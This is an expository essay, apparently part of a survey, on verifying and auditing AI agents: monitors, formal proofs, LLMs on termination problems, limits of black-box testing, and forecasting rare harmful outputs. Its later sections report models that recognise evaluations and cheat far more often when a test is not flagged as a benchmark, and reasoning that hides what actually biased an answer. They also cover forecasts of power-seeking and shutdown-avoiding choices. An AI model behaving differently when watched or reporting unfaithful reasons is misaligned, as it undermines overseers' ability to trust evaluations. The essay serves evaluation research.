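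This method requires a monitor that can observe every action and stop it, and a harmless way of stopping. A crane can usually hold its load still, but an aircraft's autopilot can't simply stop controlling the aircraft. A monitor that can only stop a program also can't make the program reach a goal, so it could keep a heater from overheating a room but couldn't make the heater warm the room.

Monitoring is harder when the harm lies in a text that the program delivers. Sending an email is an ordinary action, but the email may contain a program that will damage the recipient's computer. The monitor has to decide whether the contents are forbidden before the email leaves, which is the same problem a guard has. If the policy on contents is undecidable, no exact monitor exists. A second monitor on the recipient's computer can stop the damaging action there.

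The same distinction explains an apparent conflict with a result by Alfonseca and colleagues. As Großmann reports, they proved that no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action of a sufficiently expressive system will cause harm. Whether an action causes harm depends on its consequences, which can depend on any later computation, but the crane's monitor only has to recognise a command that someone has already classified as harmful.

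### How particular programs get verified

Verification often takes a lot of computation even when it is possible in principle. Großmann lists several worst-case results. Checking a finite-state system against specifications written in a common formal language is PSPACE-complete. Verifying simple properties of a standard type of neural network is NP-complete, and verifying one idealised type of transformer can require exponential memory. Großmann notes that these results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

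*Model checking* examines every state that a finite system can reach. For the lamp controller, this means checking six joint states. Model checkers for larger systems use formulas to represent many states at once, which works well if the system has a regular structure.

*Abstract interpretation* tracks summaries of a program's values, such as the range in which each number must lie. It resembles the coarse-graining of the previous section, except that the summary does not need an exact rule of its own. If the same summary could lead to several new ones, the analysis allows for all of them, so it never misses a possible error but can raise false alarms. Suppose a program receives a number x between 0 and 10, copies it to y, and calculates y − x. The result is always 0, but an analysis that tracks only the two ranges gives a range of −10 to 10 and flags 7 as a possible result.

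For more complicated properties, people can write a proof and have a computer check it. Amer and colleagues give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness. Writing such proofs used to take experts a lot of work, and AI agents can now do part of it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents proving that parts of a data-compression library never access memory they should not. An agent typically writes a few hundred proof steps before it runs out of context, so a large proof takes many sessions.

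Some agents mistook a timeout in the proof checker for a fault in the tools and tried to work around it, although the problem was in their proof. Such mistakes waste time but don't produce false certificates, because a small trusted program, the Rocq kernel, rechecks every proof. The agents may not add assumptions or change the trusted specifications. If a statement turns out to be unprovable, they can propose a correction, but a human has to review it.

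### Language models and the halting problem

Termination is a good test of what automatic methods can do for an undecidable problem. Specialised tools often look for a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop but can't fall forever. If a loop subtracts 1 from y as long as y is positive, y is a ranking function, so the loop must end. To prove that a program can run forever, a tool may look for a state that the program can return to. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) presents a tool that uses the second method. On the termination problems of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification software, it ranked second among the tools compared in the number of problems solved and gave no wrong answers.

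In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,328 C programs from the 2025 competition, about a third of which can run forever. The model had to classify each program as stopping on every input, able to run forever, or "unknown". For each program it classified as able to run forever, it also had to supply a *witness*, a graph of an endless path through the code. For example, one program receives a number x and adds 2 to it for as long as x is even. A witness would show the path that enters this loop with an even x and returns to the loop's beginning.

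The competition's scoring strongly discourages guessing:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "always stops" | 2 |
| Correct "can run forever", with a valid witness | 1 |
| Correct "can run forever", with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "can run forever" | −16 |
| Wrong "always stops" | −32 |

Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers from each model for every program. They calculated one score from single answers and another from groups of ten, in which any disagreement counted as "unknown". The maximum score was 4,079:

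| Model or tool | Single answers | Unanimous groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (specialised tool) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (specialised tool) | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (specialised tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

With unanimous groups, two general-purpose models from 2025 came close to the best specialised tool, although the models had more computing power and their results were not official competition entries. A method can be right about most programs that people write even though the halting problem is undecidable.

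The exact ranking is fragile because the score gives equal weight to four categories of very different sizes. One category contains only 34 programs, so a single wrong "always stops" answer there lowers the score by about 548 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON.

The models were much worse at proving their answers than at getting them right. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, the checking tool accepted its witness only 41% of the time, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similar. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but did not describe a valid endless path. Sultan and colleagues used only one checking tool, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several tools does, so the figure might be higher under the competition's rules. For "always stops", the models did not have to give a proof. Someone who needs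 a certificate therefore can't use these answers as they stand.

Scores also fell as programs got longer. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on programs with simple loops but failed on about 15% of the programs that simulate several threads running at once.

A simpler form of explanation worked better on short programs. Sultan and colleagues asked models to state exactly which inputs make a program run forever, such as "x is even" in the example above. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this condition right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the graph. On 40 others whose conditions involved products or squares, it was right 77% of the time. Its main errors were overlooking a check before the loop and naming only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

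## What tests of behaviour can show

The proofs in the previous section start from an agent's code. An auditor who can't see or understand the code has to send the agent inputs and record its outputs. This auditor knows much less than the outside predictor, who has a full description of the agent, so the auditor can be wrong about an agent whose behaviour would be easy to predict from its code.

### Moore's theorem

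In 1956 Edward Moore published *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, a paper about black boxes with finitely many internal states. At each step the experimenter feeds in a symbol, and the box moves to a new state and displays an output that depends on that state. The experimenter may also try different inputs on several copies of the box that start in the same state. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on any machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could distinguish them from the original.

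It is easy to construct other machines that would give the same results in the experiment. If the longest run has N inputs, one such machine is a copy of the original that counts its inputs. It gives the same outputs as the original for the first N inputs and different ones after that.

For example, a thermostat might have a hidden 40-bit counter. It works properly until the counter is full, after $2^{40}$ or about 1.1 trillion steps, and then leaves the heating on forever. An auditor who sent it a thousand temperature readings per second would see nothing wrong for almost 35 years. The auditor can't predict the failure because they lack information, not because the thermostat is computationally irreducible. Anyone who read the code could predict the failure to the exact step.

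Großmann cites a similar result by Agarwal (2026), that finite observations cannot in general certify an AI system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. Both results show that a machine can pass every test and still be bad, but not that this is likely. An auditor who knows that a thermostat came from an ordinary factory has good reason to doubt that it contains such a counter, but the tests add nothing to that reason.

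### When the number of states has a known limit

If the auditor knows that a device has at most m states, a finite set of tests can establish whether it behaves exactly as its specification requires. Engineers call this *conformance testing*. It works because, if two finite machines behave differently, some input sequence of bounded length will reveal the difference, and the bound depends on how many states the machines have.

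To see why, we can group the n states of the specification and the m states of the device together by the output they display, then repeatedly split any group in which the same input sends two members to different groups. After j rounds, two states are in different groups if some sequence of at most j inputs can tell them apart. Unless all the outputs are the same, there are at least two groups at the start, and every round that changes anything adds at least one more. There can't be more than n + m groups, so the splitting stops after at most n + m − 2 rounds. An auditor who can reset the device and try every sequence of n + m − 2 inputs will therefore find any difference.

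The specification of an ordinary thermostat has two states, "on" and "off", and three possible inputs: too cold, acceptable and too warm. The number of tests depends on how many states the device might have:

| Maximum number of states | Inputs per test | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 10 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 20 | about 3.5 billion |

Choosing the tests more cleverly does not avoid this growth. Suppose someone builds a thermostat that chooses the wrong setting only if its first 18 readings after a reset match a secret sequence. The thermostat needs 20 states, 18 to follow the sequence and two for normal operation. There are $3^{18}$, or about 387 million, possible sequences, and each test can rule out only one of them.

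For larger specifications, the auditor can avoid trying every sequence by using the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed separately in the 1970s. Suppose the specification has n states and the device has at most m. The tests take the device through every transition in the specification, then try every continuation of up to m − n inputs, in case the device has extra states, and finish with inputs that tell the specified states apart. With k possible inputs, this takes at most about $n^2 k^{m-n+1}$ tests. For a specification with 100 states and three inputs, that is 270,000 tests if the device may have two extra states, and about 100 trillion if it may have 20.

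Conformance testing is therefore practical for small controllers, but not for a device when the only known limit on its number of states is the size of its memory. The testing also usually requires a reset. Moore described a four-state machine whose starting state no single run can identify, because any first input takes two of the possible starting states to the same next state.

### What a clean record proves

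An auditor can learn much more cheaply how often an agent fails. If the agent fails in a share p of uses, and the auditor draws N independent tests at random from the same range of situations, the probability of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^N$$

If a system fails in about 0.03% of uses, the probability of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests is 5%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. Reducing the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

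This calculation doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it applies equally to a thermostat and to an irreducible agent with an enormous memory. However, it holds only if the tests resemble later use. The thermostat with the counter would pass a million thousand-step tests if each began with a reset, because none would show how the device behaves after running for a trillion steps.

Language models add a further source of chance, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, an automatic judge rated its answers to 1.6% of the requests harmful. When the model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, at least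 one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Ten thousand answers per prompt are expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They shift the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability of answer x in the original model and q(x) its probability in the altered one, the estimated probability of harm is

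$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose every harmful answer is a thousand times more probable in the altered model, so that the total probability of harm rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Each counts as a thousandth, which gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. By contrast, 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones.

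In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. It requires access to the model's internals, so an auditor limited to inputs and outputs can't use it. The estimates also apply only to the exact wording of a prompt, since an innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

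A test prompt can come close to causing a failure without causing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For a broad class of distributions, the statistics of extremes suggests that for large n

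$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) \approx \alpha \log n + \beta$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n. As a result, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-3}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-2}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. Shrinking it by a third again gives a probability of about 4.6% for one prompt in 10,000, and a further third gives about 13% for one in 100,000. A behaviour that was unlikely on every test prompt can therefore be fairly likely on the worst prompt in deployment.

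The main experiment used prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without repeated sampling. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

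Forecasts were better for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For these questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no test prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

In these experiments, the forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests, far fewer than the billions that popular models receive. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured risk as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

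They trace such errors partly to rare kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 uses will include about ten examples. Two models could behave identically on common prompts but differently on the rare ones, much as Moore's machines differ only after the experiment ends. A forecast based only on the common prompts would be the same for both models, so it would be wrong about at least one.

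Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They allow only adjustments that lower a prompt's risk score, so that the model doesn't become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a median factor of 3.3 for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. So a designer can make an agent's failures easier to forecast, at least for the kinds of prompt used in training.

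### Agents that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, so test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion of being tested can change a model's behaviour, though it doesn't always. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the results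 very tentative, and they come from a single environment. Großmann also cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

If an auditor's tests all looked like benchmarks to Fable 5.2, running more of them would measure the 7% more precisely without revealing the 34%. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release, which would make them harder to distinguish from ordinary use. This works less well if users' requests later change or if adversaries adapt their prompts to the model.

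### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

Researchers can also ask the agent what it would do. In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained one language model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggested that it had access to information that its behaviour did not reveal.

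Such a model may work out its answer internally and then report the property in question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that Binder and colleagues recognised this possibility, which they called self-simulation. Self-simulation would give accurate predictions but would not be a shortcut, because the model works out the answer in order to predict it. Even an irreducible agent can predict itself this way, so success on this test is not evidence that its behaviour is reducible.

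Another explanation is that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later study that found this effect. A model resembles itself most closely, so it should predict itself best even without special access. The study found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what similarity explained.

More recent experiments mostly suggest that a model has no advantage over an outside observer in predicting its own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and the other's, and neither predicted itself better than the other model did after the same training. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested other supposed signs of introspection and found that a simple linear formula applied to the input matched the model's own performance.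 However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models needed much less training data to explain themselves than to explain other models.

These results are fairly encouraging for an auditor. If special access exists, its advantage is small enough to disappear in several experiments, so an outsider with enough records can often predict about as well as the model itself. But most of the questions concern simple features of short answers, and predicting those does not show that anyone could predict a long series of actions.

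### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

An auditor can test reducibility more directly when a model writes out its reasoning. The auditor can stop the model partway and ask for its answer. If this answer usually matches the one the model gives after reasoning to the end, the rest of the reasoning wasn't needed to predict the answer.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the model's answer depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. The worst-case theorems about long chains of reasoning in the fifth section are therefore little help in working out how much of a particular chain a predictor can skip.

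Suppose a model stopped after a tenth of its reasoning gives the same answer as it would after finishing, for 90% of prompts. An auditor can then predict most answers from a tenth of the text, but the 90% figure doesn't show which predictions are wrong. The figure also has to be compared with guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time on questions with four equally common answers. Even a reliable tenfold speedup would be compatible with irreducibility, which rules out only speedups that keep growing with the length of the run.

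Some models can now solve fairly hard problems without writing any reasoning. According to 凤凰网, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A predictor can still get the answer to such a problem by asking the model for it immediately, but not by reading its reasoning, because none is written.

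Written reasoning can also be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when something in the prompt biased a model's answer, the model generally gave other reasons for that answer. Stopping the model early avoids this problem because the auditor compares only the answers.
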